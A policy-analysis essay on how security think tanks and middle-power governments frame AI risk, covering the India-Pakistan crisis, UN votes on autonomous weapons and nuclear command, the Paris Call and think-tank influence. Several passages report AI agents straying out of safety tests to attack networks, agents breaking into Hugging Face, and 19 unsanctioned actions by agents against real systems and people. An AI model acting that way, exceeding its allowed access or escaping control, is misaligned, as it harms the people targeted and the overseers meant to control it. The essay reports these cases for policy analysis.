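The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan offers some evidence on whether firing missiles that could be carrying nuclear warheads leads to nuclear use. *Marka-e-Haq One Year On* (Khan, Mir and Abbas, 2026), a CISS study that uses Pakistan's name for the conflict, reports that India fired BrahMos cruise missiles into Pakistan. It describes the missile as able to carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so Pakistan could not have been certain what was coming. Pakistan answered with conventional weapons, and a ceasefire followed on 10 May. Such missiles therefore do not automatically lead to nuclear use, but one crisis cannot show how often they would.

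### What changed in the texts

The argument predates the fighting. Ghalib (2025) warned of false alarms, hacked data and an AI arms race in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, an ISSI brief from January 2025. Ghalib wanted people to stay in charge of critical decisions. Ghalib also wanted states to build their own AI, because foreign systems could expose them to spying. The brief does not mention India, but Mirza and other speakers at the April conference applied the argument to India two weeks before the missile strikes.

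After the fighting, CISS published more about speed and confusion in a crisis. Khan and colleagues surveyed 59 Pakistani specialists, and more than 83% said new military technologies were destabilising. When asked how, 64% chose ambiguity about escalation, 59% chose shorter decision time and 44% chose better targeting and surveillance. Autonomous systems came fourth, at 27%. The danger Mirza had stressed, that India could find the weapons, was therefore not the most common answer.

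The survey asked about AI together with drones, cyber operations and surveillance, so it is unclear how much of the 83% concerns AI. Khan and colleagues call shorter decision time the "primary escalation driver" because 11 of the 35 respondents who chose it (31%) thought a major crisis was highly likely, against four of the other 24 (17%). These numbers are small. If three more of the 24 had given that answer, the two percentages would have been almost the same.

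The recommendations became more military. About 85% of the specialists wanted Pakistan to strengthen or recalibrate its deterrent, and the study lists new anti-ship missiles and a new army rocket force among the steps already taken. These steps would help Pakistan retaliate but would not give its leaders more time. In *South Asia's AI Arms Race*, Hussain and Khan of CISS also propose measures that would give leaders more time, namely better communication channels, talks on AI in command systems and agreements on its responsible use.

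AI may not be the main cause of the pressure. In August 2026, CISS (2026) blamed a "use-it-or-lose-it" dilemma on signs that India was keeping its nuclear forces closer to readiness. Such a change would worry Pakistan even if India's targeting software were poor.

### The same argument from officials

Pakistani diplomats and ministers make much the same case abroad. In April 2025, Pakistan's ambassador to the UN, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, warned that military AI could start new arms races and destabilise regions, according to *Pakistan warns of consequences of military AI* (2025) by APP, the state news agency. In September, the defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, pointed to the fighting, telling the Security Council that autonomous munitions and fast dual-capable cruise missiles had reportedly been used for the first time in a clash between nuclear-armed states, according to The Express Tribune's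 *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability* (2025). He called for a ban on military uses of AI without meaningful human control, according to APP. Pakistan has also made formal proposals on autonomous weapons at the UN.

Asif added that AI must not become a tool of "technological monopoly". Mirza had similarly complained that access to advanced technology depends on politics. Pakistan thus wants limits on military AI and wider access to the technology, and both would help the side that is behind. India has less reason to accept them, particularly since it also arms against China. In APP's *At UN, Pakistan highlights India's new threats to strike again*, a Pakistani ambassador says that India's sense of technological superiority has made it bolder, and that Pakistan's offer of mutual restraint on weapons is still open. The two countries last held formal talks on nuclear and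 conventional confidence-building more than a decade ago.

### General-purpose AI in the Pakistani texts

Pakistani authors usually use "control" to mean human control of weapons, as most of the Japanese and South Korean authors do. Mirza warned that automated nuclear forces could make human prudence "meaningless". Rendall and colleagues treat losing control of the AI itself as a separate risk from war.

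The subject comes up briefly. The acronyms in the CISS proceedings include artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and Jean-Marc Rickli of GCSP in Geneva told the conference that "kill switches" for autonomous systems deserved serious attention. *Artificial Intelligence*, an older opinion article by an SVI researcher in Eurasia Review, comes closer, warning that badly programmed AI may not give enough weight to human safety. Abbas writes about general-purpose models, including the use of Claude in the war with Iran, but his concern is that they give commanders unreliable advice. In *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (2026), Sahar Khan, an analyst who used to work at a Washington think tank, dismisses machines starting wars as a "science-fiction scenario" and worries about faster weapons and less time for decisions.

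Yet an AI system that escaped its developers could start the kind of crisis these authors fear. The CISS article on non-nuclear AI begins with a leak in July 2026, when hackers published more than 19,000 files from India's Kudankulam nuclear power plant. The author then imagines an attacker using AI to probe the plant's suppliers during a crisis, while Indian software wrongly flags the probe as an attack on nuclear command. The attacker in this scenario is human, but in October India's CERT-In warned that some of the AI agents attacking computer networks had strayed out of companies' safety tests. One of those agents could set off the same alarm without anyone ordering an attack. Pakistan could truthfully deny responsibility over a hotline, but India would have little reason to believe it, and neither government could call the agent off.

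## What these states have signed, refused and voted for

Pakistan's diplomats at the United Nations raise AI mainly as a weapons issue. An AI agent that escaped from a company's test would instead come up at the summits where ministers discuss general-purpose AI. The two sets of talks have different members and rules, and a government can cooperate in one and obstruct the other. Britain, for example, wants the G20 to agree on standards for frontier models but voted against a UN resolution on human control of nuclear command systems.

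### Two sets of talks

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with Geneva to follow in 2027. Digital, science and economy ministers usually lead for their governments, as Josephine Teo does for Singapore and Albert Rösti for Switzerland. Signing a summit's closing declaration is voluntary and creates no legal duty.

Foreign and defence ministries handle the talks on military AI, which take place in three settings:

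- **The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons** is a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its members set up an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. The members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a decision.
- **The UN General Assembly** votes on resolutions about autonomous weapons and military AI. A majority is enough, but the resolutions do not bind anyone.
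- **The meetings on responsible military AI** in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña cover a wider range of uses, including software that only recommends targets. Their texts are voluntary.

A government that dislikes a summit declaration can decline to sign it while the others go ahead, but under the weapons convention a single government can block an agreement.

### The record of ten states

The UN's press office names the states that opposed a resolution or abstained, but not those that voted for it, so "For or no vote" in the table means that a state is on neither list. A question mark means that an entry still needs checking against an official list of signatories, as most entries for the four summit declarations do. The table has no column for the A Coruña text because all ten states' entries would need the same check.

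| State | AI summit declarations, 2023–26 | Autonomous weapons, and military AI (two UN votes, December 2025) | AI in nuclear command (UN vote, December 2025) | Paris Call (first signatories, 9 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Signed Seoul; others ? | For or no vote | Not against | No |
| Britain | Refused Paris; others ? | For or no vote | Against | No |
| Canada | ? | For or no vote | Not against | Yes |
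| India | ? | For or no vote | Not against | No |
| Israel | ? | Against both | Against | No |
| Japan | ? | For or no vote | Not against | No |
| Pakistan | ? | For or no vote | Not against | No |
| Singapore | ? | For or no vote | Not against | No |
| South Korea | ? | For or no vote | Not against | No |
| Switzerland | ? | For or no vote | Not against | No |

The votes come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, a summary of the meeting on 1 December 2025. The Assembly's own record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), confirms the total on autonomous weapons, with 164 states in favour, six against and seven abstaining. Sixteen of the 193 members cast no vote. "Not against" is even weaker evidence of support in the nuclear column, because 44 states abstained and the summary does not name them.

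The table's UN votes stop at 2025. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports a later count in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The count appears to refer to a committee vote in autumn 2026, but it does not show how each state voted.

### India and Israel change places

The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, also voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. India was one of five states that opposed it, along with Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger, according to Computer Weekly. Israel was one of eight that abstained. By December 2025 Israel was voting against, and India was not listed among the states that opposed or abstained.

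India's more recent record is therefore less of an obstacle to the leading role Chadha wants for it. The United States moved the other way, from being on neither list in 2023 to opposing the 2025 resolution, so Israel's change brought Israel into line with its main ally. Some of this movement may reflect differences between the two texts. The 2025 resolution called on members of the weapons convention to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", which a state that does not want a treaty has good reason to oppose.

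Israel also opposed the broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to five. The resolution set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva and did not limit weapons. Sixty-three states had already joined as co-sponsors, and the Dutch delegate who introduced it told the committee that its sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes this resolution and the nuclear one as early efforts to understand what military AI might do.

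### Three years of drafting on autonomous weapons

In 2023 the members of the weapons convention told their expert group to draft elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let governments that wanted a treaty work with those that wanted at most a statement of principles. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a single text from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) tracks support for the text. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries did.

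On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A narrow definition could exclude weapons that armies already use. When AFP reported the agreement, the text was not yet public and campaigners were accusing leading countries of delay.

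In November, a review conference in Geneva took up the harder question of whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 states to move towards negotiating a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". About 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The talks ended on 21 November with a promise of further discussions to develop new rules within two years. The agreement does not settle whether those rules will be binding, which the 2023 mandate had also left open.

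The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Deen's headline calls it a dead end. The diplomat's view fits the evidence best. The process has a deadline and an agreed definition, but the three opponents conceded nothing that would restrict their weapons.

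Russia openly objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Reuters describes the opponents as big arms producers, which suggests a motive for all three, though none of them gave it as a reason.

The Geneva talks run by consensus, which explains how 164 votes in New York could produce so little there. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, as Canada and others did on landmines. A treaty made that way could be stricter and quicker, but it would bind only the states that joined, and its opponents include states whose armies are already fighting with AI. Middle powers would have to choose between a strong treaty and a weak one that includes those states.

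### Britain, Israel and nuclear command

The resolution on AI in nuclear command had much less support, with 118 states in favour, nine against and 44 abstaining. It demanded that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, people keep control and oversight of the systems that command them, including any that use AI. Britain and Israel voted against it, along with the United States, Russia, France, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

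Six of the nine states known, or believed by most experts, to have nuclear weapons opposed the text. China, India and Pakistan did not, and may have abstained. It would be odd if Pakistan abstained or stayed away, because its officials so often warn about machines in nuclear decisions. Only the full voting record can show whether it did.

Britain's vote shows that it would not accept this particular commitment from the General Assembly, not that it wants to let software launch missiles. The resolution tied human control to the elimination of nuclear weapons, and a government that relies on deterrence could object to that part, or to the word "demanded", while keeping people in charge of its own weapons. But a British minister who asks other governments to agree that people must always control AI will have to explain why Britain opposed a text that applied that principle to nuclear weapons.

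### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments, companies and researchers in Paris to discuss frontier models. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Canada is the only one of the ten states to have signed. The declaration remains open for others to sign.

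The Paris Call covers loss of control, the danger that is hardest to find in most of the defence institutes' work. Its signatories promise a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to misuse in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also agree to publish their test findings, except for sensitive details, in a standard format in a shared public repository. This would help a state like Australia, whose testing institute has a small budget, or one with no such institute.

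In a second commitment, the Paris signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards "across the model lifecycle", which includes testing before release. This would fill the gap that ASPI's leaders and Greminger left by concentrating on release. But "competent national authorities" set or recognise those standards, and the authority that matters most for OpenAI is that of the United States, which did not sign.

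OpenAI did sign, and so did Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents attacked. Anthropic, Microsoft and six other companies also joined, but Google and Meta did not. Some of the companies, including Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia, come from countries whose governments stayed out. The French foreign-policy institute Ifri also signed the commitment, whereas most of the think tanks in the earlier sections only comment on what governments agree.

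Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the companies promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down, but that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak. The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk. A company could keep every promise in it, including running tests and publishing the results, and still build a system that nobody knows how to control. The Paris Call is therefore much weaker than the ban Browne wants and closer to the guardrails that Andy Burnham proposed three weeks later.

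Britain did not sign, although Burnham says a lot about the subject. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that after the meeting London wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. That is a reason to prefer a British process to a French one, but it is not a stated reason for not signing. Britain also declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. The reasons it gave then still need checking against the government's statements.

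The Dutch foreign ministry published the same text as a diplomatic statement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The Netherlands also chaired the expert group on autonomous weapons and introduced the UN resolution on military AI, so its diplomats are well placed to notice a danger that neither set of talks covers well, such as a general-purpose model that misleads officers inside a command system.

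### Did New Delhi sideline safety?

People who think safety became a lower priority can point to the summits' names, which changed from "safety" at the first to "impact" at the fourth. They can also point to New Delhi, where neither Narendra Modi's opening vision nor the Observer Research Foundation's recommendations dealt with loss of control. Ministers who spend a two-day summit on skills, access and digital infrastructure have less time for a danger that only governments acting together can address.

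On the opposite reading, New Delhi widened the meaning of safety to include what matters to poorer countries. A farmer or a patient can suffer because an AI system works badly in the local language or because none is available. Access is also a safety question, as most governments found two months after the summit when they could not use Mythos to protect their systems.

The second reading is right about access, but that does not refute the first. A poor country that gains affordable models is no safer from an uncontrolled model built elsewhere, and it would have fewer means to respond than a rich country. The two concerns compete for time on an agenda but are compatible, and India's own guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among the main risks. The dispute should be decided by whether the New Delhi declaration kept the earlier summits' language on catastrophe and loss of control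 while adding new subjects, or dropped it to make room. Answering that requires a line-by-line comparison of the declarations, since speeches and summit titles are weak evidence.

The text of the Paris Call both names loss of control as a risk and calls for AI that is "widely available to all" and for test results that countries in different regions can use. But the first six governments to sign it all represent rich countries. Poorer countries may be reluctant to support a safety agreement they had no part in writing, even if they face the same danger.

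Those countries have a seat at the United Nations, which has set up a scientific panel on AI and held its first dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July. Governments disagree about how large the UN's role should be. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. How each of the ten states voted still needs checking.

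Only 43% of the states that took part supported the draft, compared with 93% for the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. The comparison is rough because the two proposals were different, but it suggests that governments disagree more about where to discuss AI than about whether to discuss it. The summits have avoided that dispute by letting each host choose whom to invite, which also lets each host change the subject.

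## Whether the institutes' framing shapes state positions

Governments rarely credit a think tank when they explain a vote or a signature. Some states took positions that resemble the advice of a domestic institute, but this is weak evidence of influence, because the institute may have followed the government or both may have reacted to the same event. Australia is the best-documented case. ASPI published an article in its magazine calling for an AI safety institute in September 2025, and the government announced one eleven weeks later.

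### How an institute can reach a government

Commissioned work is the most direct way for institutes to influence state positions, because officials who pay for a study usually read it. But those officials also choose the question. Britain's defence ministry hired RUSI to study the army's future, not whether anyone should build superintelligence. In a rarer arrangement, CIGI ran a scenario exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in which officials spent a day on questions that included losing control of AI.

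People also carry ideas between jobs. Justin Bassi worked in government before he led ASPI, and Pankaj Saran was India's deputy national security adviser before he became NatStrat's convenor. Leaders who come from government give an institute useful contacts, but the institute may then repeat what they learned in office. A researcher who left an institute to advise a minister would be better evidence that institutes influence governments.

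GCSP in Geneva specialises in informal diplomacy, and other institutes do some of it too. ASPI's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2026) lists dialogues with Japan, New Zealand, Vietnam, Singapore and Australia's AUKUS partners, as well as conferences for policymakers and experts. Counting who attended such a meeting is much easier than finding out whether an official later did anything differently.

An institute can also give officials words to use. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the superintelligence bill that Alex Sobel introduced in Britain, so the group's definition of superintelligence reached Parliament in a proposed law. Most borrowing is harder to trace, because an official may take a phrase from a briefing paper without citing it.

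### Why influence is hard to prove

The American sociologist Carol Weiss, who studied how officials use research, concluded in the 1970s that a study seldom settles a particular decision. More often, research slowly changes the terms in which officials think about a problem, and they may not remember where those terms came from. If she was right, the institutes' greatest influence on state positions would also be the hardest to document.

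In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described proposals that circulate for years until a crisis or a change of government makes them useful to someone. He saw little point in tracing an idea to its origin, because every author had borrowed from an earlier one. Donald Abelson, who compared American and Canadian institutes in *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002), warned against judging their success by newspaper mentions and appearances before legislative committees, which show an institute's visibility but not necessarily its influence.

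Some of the relevant work is secret, and both institutes and governments have reasons to misreport the institutes' influence on policy. Institutes may exaggerate it to get their grants renewed, while ministers may prefer to present borrowed ideas as their own.

Because direct proof is rare, the practical question is whether influence explains the evidence better than anything else does. Four tests help:

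1. Priority: the institute published the idea before the government adopted it.
2. Contact: the officials who made the decision met the idea.
3. Wording: the government's text repeats the institute's language or its particular set of proposals.
4. Rival causes: nothing else explains the outcome as well.

An article that appeared after a decision, or that officials had no contact with, is very unlikely to have influenced it. Showing that officials read an article before the decision proves little, however, since hundreds of articles appear before any decision and officials read many of them. Shared wording is strong evidence only if the wording is unusual. Two texts that both include a promise to keep people safe may be unrelated, but if a government document repeated an institute's arithmetic mistake, it would be very hard to explain except by influence. Judging whether something else caused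 the decision is hardest, because it requires imagining the same decision without the article.

### Australia's safety institute

In a September article, Greg Sadler and Luke Freeman made four requests, including an institute to test AI models. The government announced the institute on 25 November.

The article came before the announcement, but others had already called for the institute, and the government had already promised it. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) dates the first calls to 2023. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a research centre in Sydney, said the announcement confirmed a 2024 commitment.

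| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Australian AI safety specialists begin to ask for an institute |
| 2024 | Australia signs the Seoul Declaration and commits to joining an international network of safety institutes |
| March 2025 | Hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens ask for an institute in an open letter |
| 8 April 2025 | Sadler asks for one in The Strategist |
| 10 September 2025 | Sadler and Freeman ask for one in The Strategist |
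| November 2025 | The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) asks for one in a report with the consulting firm Kearney |
| 25 November 2025 | The government announces the institute |

Sadler's April article in The Strategist was itself a reminder of the Seoul promise, so he cannot have given the government the idea.

There is better evidence that officials came across the campaigners' arguments through other channels than through ASPI's magazine. Good Ancestors, the charity that Sadler runs, sent a submission on AI risks to the Department of Home Affairs on 29 August, twelve days before the article. Sadler also said that supporters had signed letters, made submissions and contacted members of Parliament. But the ministers who announced the institute, Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, were responsible for industry and science, so a submission to Home Affairs is only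 indirect evidence of what they had read.

The wording of the announcement suggests that the article did not shape it. In the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025), ministers say that the institute will "evaluate emerging AI capabilities". This resembles Sadler and Freeman's request for "sovereign evaluations", but safety institutes everywhere test models. The announcement refers to consumer rights, fair competition, deepfake pornography and apps that undress people in photographs, but does not mention ASPI, national security or loss of control. Sadler had suggested in April that Australia put "security" in the institute's name, as Britain had done, but ministers chose "safety". The announcement met only one of the four requests in the September article, and the government had already promised to meet that one.

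Many other factors could also explain Australia's decision to create an AI safety institute. Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and South Korea already had such institutes, and the Business Council of Australia, digital rights groups and youth groups wanted one. The government was also about to publish a National AI Plan and announced the institute during its National AI Week. ATSE pointed out in *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025) that it had recommended the institute too. Its report came out before the announcement, but only by a week, and a government is unlikely to have designed a new public body in that time.

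Sadler credited the hundreds of people who had campaigned, and they may have helped, because the government had left its promise unfulfilled for about eighteen months and could have waited longer. ASPI's part was to publish two of the campaign's many appeals.

The minister, Charlton, stressed misalignment on 7 July 2026, and ASPI leaders Justin Bassi and David Wroe did so later that month. A reader who compared only their language could easily credit ASPI with a concern that the minister had voiced first.

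The new institute's planned work is also broader than some security specialists would like. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, the institute plans to work on both frontier risks and immediate harms, especially to marginalised people. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* recommends a narrow mission of national-security testing, guided by intelligence about adversaries.

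### Calls for limits in India and Britain

Contact between institutes and officials was much closer in India. The chairman of the National Security Advisory Board launched the Strategic Foresight Group's report in January 2026, and a member of the board wrote its foreword. Yet the government has not restricted imports of the "totally unacceptable" models, and it spent much of the year trying to get access to Mythos, which would probably have been on the list. Schwab and colleagues, who reviewed AI rules in twenty jurisdictions up to 30 July, found only one binding Indian provision, which requires online platforms to report certain unlawful material and does not limit what a model can do.

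Des Browne's proposal to ban superintelligence also reached the people who could have adopted it. Peers had debated a moratorium in January, and more than 70 parliamentarians later wrote to the prime minister in support of a ban, but the government refused. Andy Burnham did say in November that humans must always retain control of AI, which sounds like Browne's definition of sovereignty, but the phrase is too common to trace to one author. Burnham could also have drawn on evidence from Britain's own AI Security Institute, which Schwab and colleagues note had recorded 19 cases, in ten test runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

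The deployment plan that RUSI's guest authors published in February is closer to British policy, but it may simply have matched what ministers already thought. Baroness Lloyd had told the Lords in January that Britain's advantage depended on being competitive in AI.

### Four other explanations

Dependence on the United States explains much of this pattern. A government that relies on American models and protection has reason to choose measures that cost American companies little. In March 2025 an association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and X complained to the Trump administration about Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, as Sadler reported in April. He recommended a safety institute partly because it would avoid a fight over such rules. The government created the institute and, a week after announcing it, released a plan without the guardrails.

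The technology industry's influence is hard to separate from dependence on the United States, because companies can lobby a foreign government through Washington. They don't always oppose safety measures, since official testing can reassure their customers. But a law can let a minister block a product, so their interests also favour testing bodies without legal powers. Arms manufacturers fund several institutes and would gain from the budgets that deterrence papers recommend, but they have less at stake in rules for general-purpose models.

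Public opinion probably made the Australian institute easier to announce. In a University of Queensland survey that month, only 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 90% said an institute would make them trust AI more. But it is easy for respondents to agree that a safety institute would increase their trust, and the researcher who led the survey appeared in the campaign's press release. Public distrust cannot explain why ministers announced the institute and abandoned the guardrails within a week of each other.

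Incidents best explain the timing of events in 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the American response to the Hugging Face break-in. Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, members of a House subcommittee requested a briefing, and Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. No think-tank paper discussed here produced a reaction that fast.

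But an incident does not determine how a government responds. After the break-in, ASPI's leaders wanted a global regime, Hugging Face's staff advised defenders to keep a downloadable model ready, and India's CERT-In recommended better cyber security. If Kingdon is right, an institute's framing can have the most influence at such times, because officials under pressure look for a proposal somebody has already written.

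### Fear of losing control and support for speed

An institute can convince officials that a danger is real and still fail to change their policy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 American national-security practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, about 87% of whom had worked for the US government or still did. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed a break-in.

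Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% put the chance at 10% or higher. About 38% wanted to balance speed and safety in AI development, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% favoured speed despite seeing a 10% or higher chance of losing control, since 87% and 29% add up to 116%.

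A minority of respondents prioritised speed, and only 2% did so strongly. 10% wanted developers to prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, and 61% supported arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Many also thought the country was already running more risk than it should. Fifty-six respondents estimated the chance that AI will kill more than 10 million people before 2050 and gave the highest risk that society should accept. About 45% of them put the danger above their own limit, and another 16% put it in the same range.

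Their other answers suggest how someone could hold both views. They named misuse by adversaries as a threat more often than any other, and many feared that rivals' AI would erode American superiority. Someone who expects China to build powerful AI anyway may think that an American slowdown would leave the danger in place and also cause the United States to lose to China. Lord Markham reasoned this way in Britain.

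The respondents were not representative. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and personal recommendations, so people who already take AI seriously may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call to prohibit superintelligence, supported the survey. All the respondents were American. Officials in Canberra or New Delhi might weigh the same fear differently because they have no lead in frontier AI to protect.

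### Leicht's case against steering the frontier

Even a government that adopted an institute's position on frontier AI might not change what OpenAI or Anthropic does. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) that safety advocates greatly overrate what middle powers can do.

Leicht's best example is the European Union, which has a much larger market than any middle power. It has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and he expects it to back down whenever a rule seriously hinders an American developer, because the developer can ask Washington to retaliate. He thinks that foreign rules worked best when mid-level officials negotiated them and few politicians noticed, and that AI is now too prominent for that. He is equally sceptical of the United Nations, which cannot make a major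 power do anything it opposes.

Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. Advocates who ask a government to use its limited influence on the world's behalf lose credibility with ministers who want help for their own country. American opponents can then dismiss AI safety as a foreign plan to control American companies, which makes an international agreement less likely.

He would have safety specialists help governments prepare for AI instead. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments are slow to adopt defences. If American companies take over work once done in a middle power, its government cannot tax them as Washington can. Uneven access to military AI could also start wars. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) concludes that middle powers can compete in adopting AI, which is close to what McDonald and colleagues recommended for Britain and Canada.

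This programme would do little about a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control. Leicht answers that a middle power cannot prevent that anyway, so it should work on the dangers it can reduce. His critics can reply that even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth a great deal. The disagreement depends on how small that chance is, and on whether failed attempts reduce it further.

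### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues compared Leicht's argument with the rules that governments have written. Of the 382 relevant provisions they found in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, only 22% were in binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction legally requires developers of general-purpose models to have them evaluated or to report serious incidents. Prohibitions cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, and 56% of prohibitions do not specify who would detect a breach.

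Middle powers have so far put very few constraints on frontier developers, which supports Leicht's argument. But this does not show that constraints would fail, because governments have hardly tried them. South Korea is the exception, as the only jurisdiction in the study outside the EU to have written its own binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI. It defines the models it covers partly by the computing power used in training. Its experience with American companies will test Leicht's argument better than voluntary guidelines can.

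The count may also understate what governments can achieve. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an instruction. In Chile, shopping websites began identifying their chatbots as AI after the consumer agency merely recommended it. But the study leaves out defence and national security, so it offers little evidence about the rules that matter most to defence institutes.

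Schwab and colleagues also report a dispute over whether strict rules in one market can change a model everywhere. One side argues that a company can sell the same model worldwide and give Europeans more paperwork. The other notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for safety measures in the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would be expensive. If the second argument is right, a large group of buyers could affect frontier models without first persuading Washington.

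### Coalitions

Several proposals aim to give middle powers more influence by having them work together. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or use AI from several suppliers. Only sharing sovereignty depends on a coalition.

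Forethought, a research group, goes further and suggests that countries that supply chips should trade them for guaranteed access to frontier AI. To deter Washington from breaking the deal, allies would be able to destroy American data centres if it withdrew access. Forethought concedes that this is far from anything politicians would now consider. According to Leicht, a paper by ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture relies on a similar threat, the sabotage of digital infrastructure, to force limits on AI development.

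Leicht objects that the coalition would be weakest when it needed to carry out its threat, because each member would gain by leaving. If Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands threatened the United States together, the first to make a separate deal would probably get the best terms, and the others would be left to face Washington's anger.

Leicht's own later proposal has the same weakness. In an interview with Tom Reed, he said that allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of about US$500 billion over four years. The coalition would have to resist American pressure for years without any member leaving, and it would add another developer to the race. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj admires Leicht's honesty about the cost but warns that the plan could become a reason to do nothing, since Leicht regards anything cheaper as self-deception.

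### Treaties and the superpowers' calculation

Treaty advocates give middle powers a different role. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before a developer in a third country caught up, so all other countries would have to join.

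The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The training ban starts at a hundredth of California's legal threshold for a "frontier" model, so countries without a frontier developer might also have to stop some projects. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They expect smaller states to follow once the superpowers agree, and other states with leverage over AI development might later join the governing council.

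*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two superpowers might want to stop racing out of self-interest. Each state can race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The choice depends largely on how bad each state thinks the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning.

A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose the rivals are equal, victory is worth 1 and defeat is worth 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning, so a pause is worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses will almost certainly win unless there is a catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 minus 15% of the harm a catastrophe would do. A state therefore gains by cheating if it thinks a catastrophe would be less than about 2.3 times as bad as victory would be good. If it thinks a catastrophe would be worse than that,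 it prefers to pause as long as it trusts the other to do the same. If it expects the other to race, it will race too, because in this version its own restraint would not remove the danger.

Two Future of Life Institute employees co-wrote the paper, and its model contains no middle powers. A middle power added to the model would have no chance of winning and would suffer the same catastrophe, so it should prefer a pause almost regardless of the numbers. Its vote for a ban is therefore unsurprising and gives Washington and Beijing little reason to follow.

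A middle power might do more by changing what the superpowers believe about how likely they are to lose control of AI and how much harm that would do. Neutral inspectors or a meeting place in Geneva could also make each side more confident that the other had stopped. Britain's record of 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents gives American and Chinese officials evidence they can examine for themselves. British testers did not need a treaty to collect it, although the companies still decide which models to let them test.
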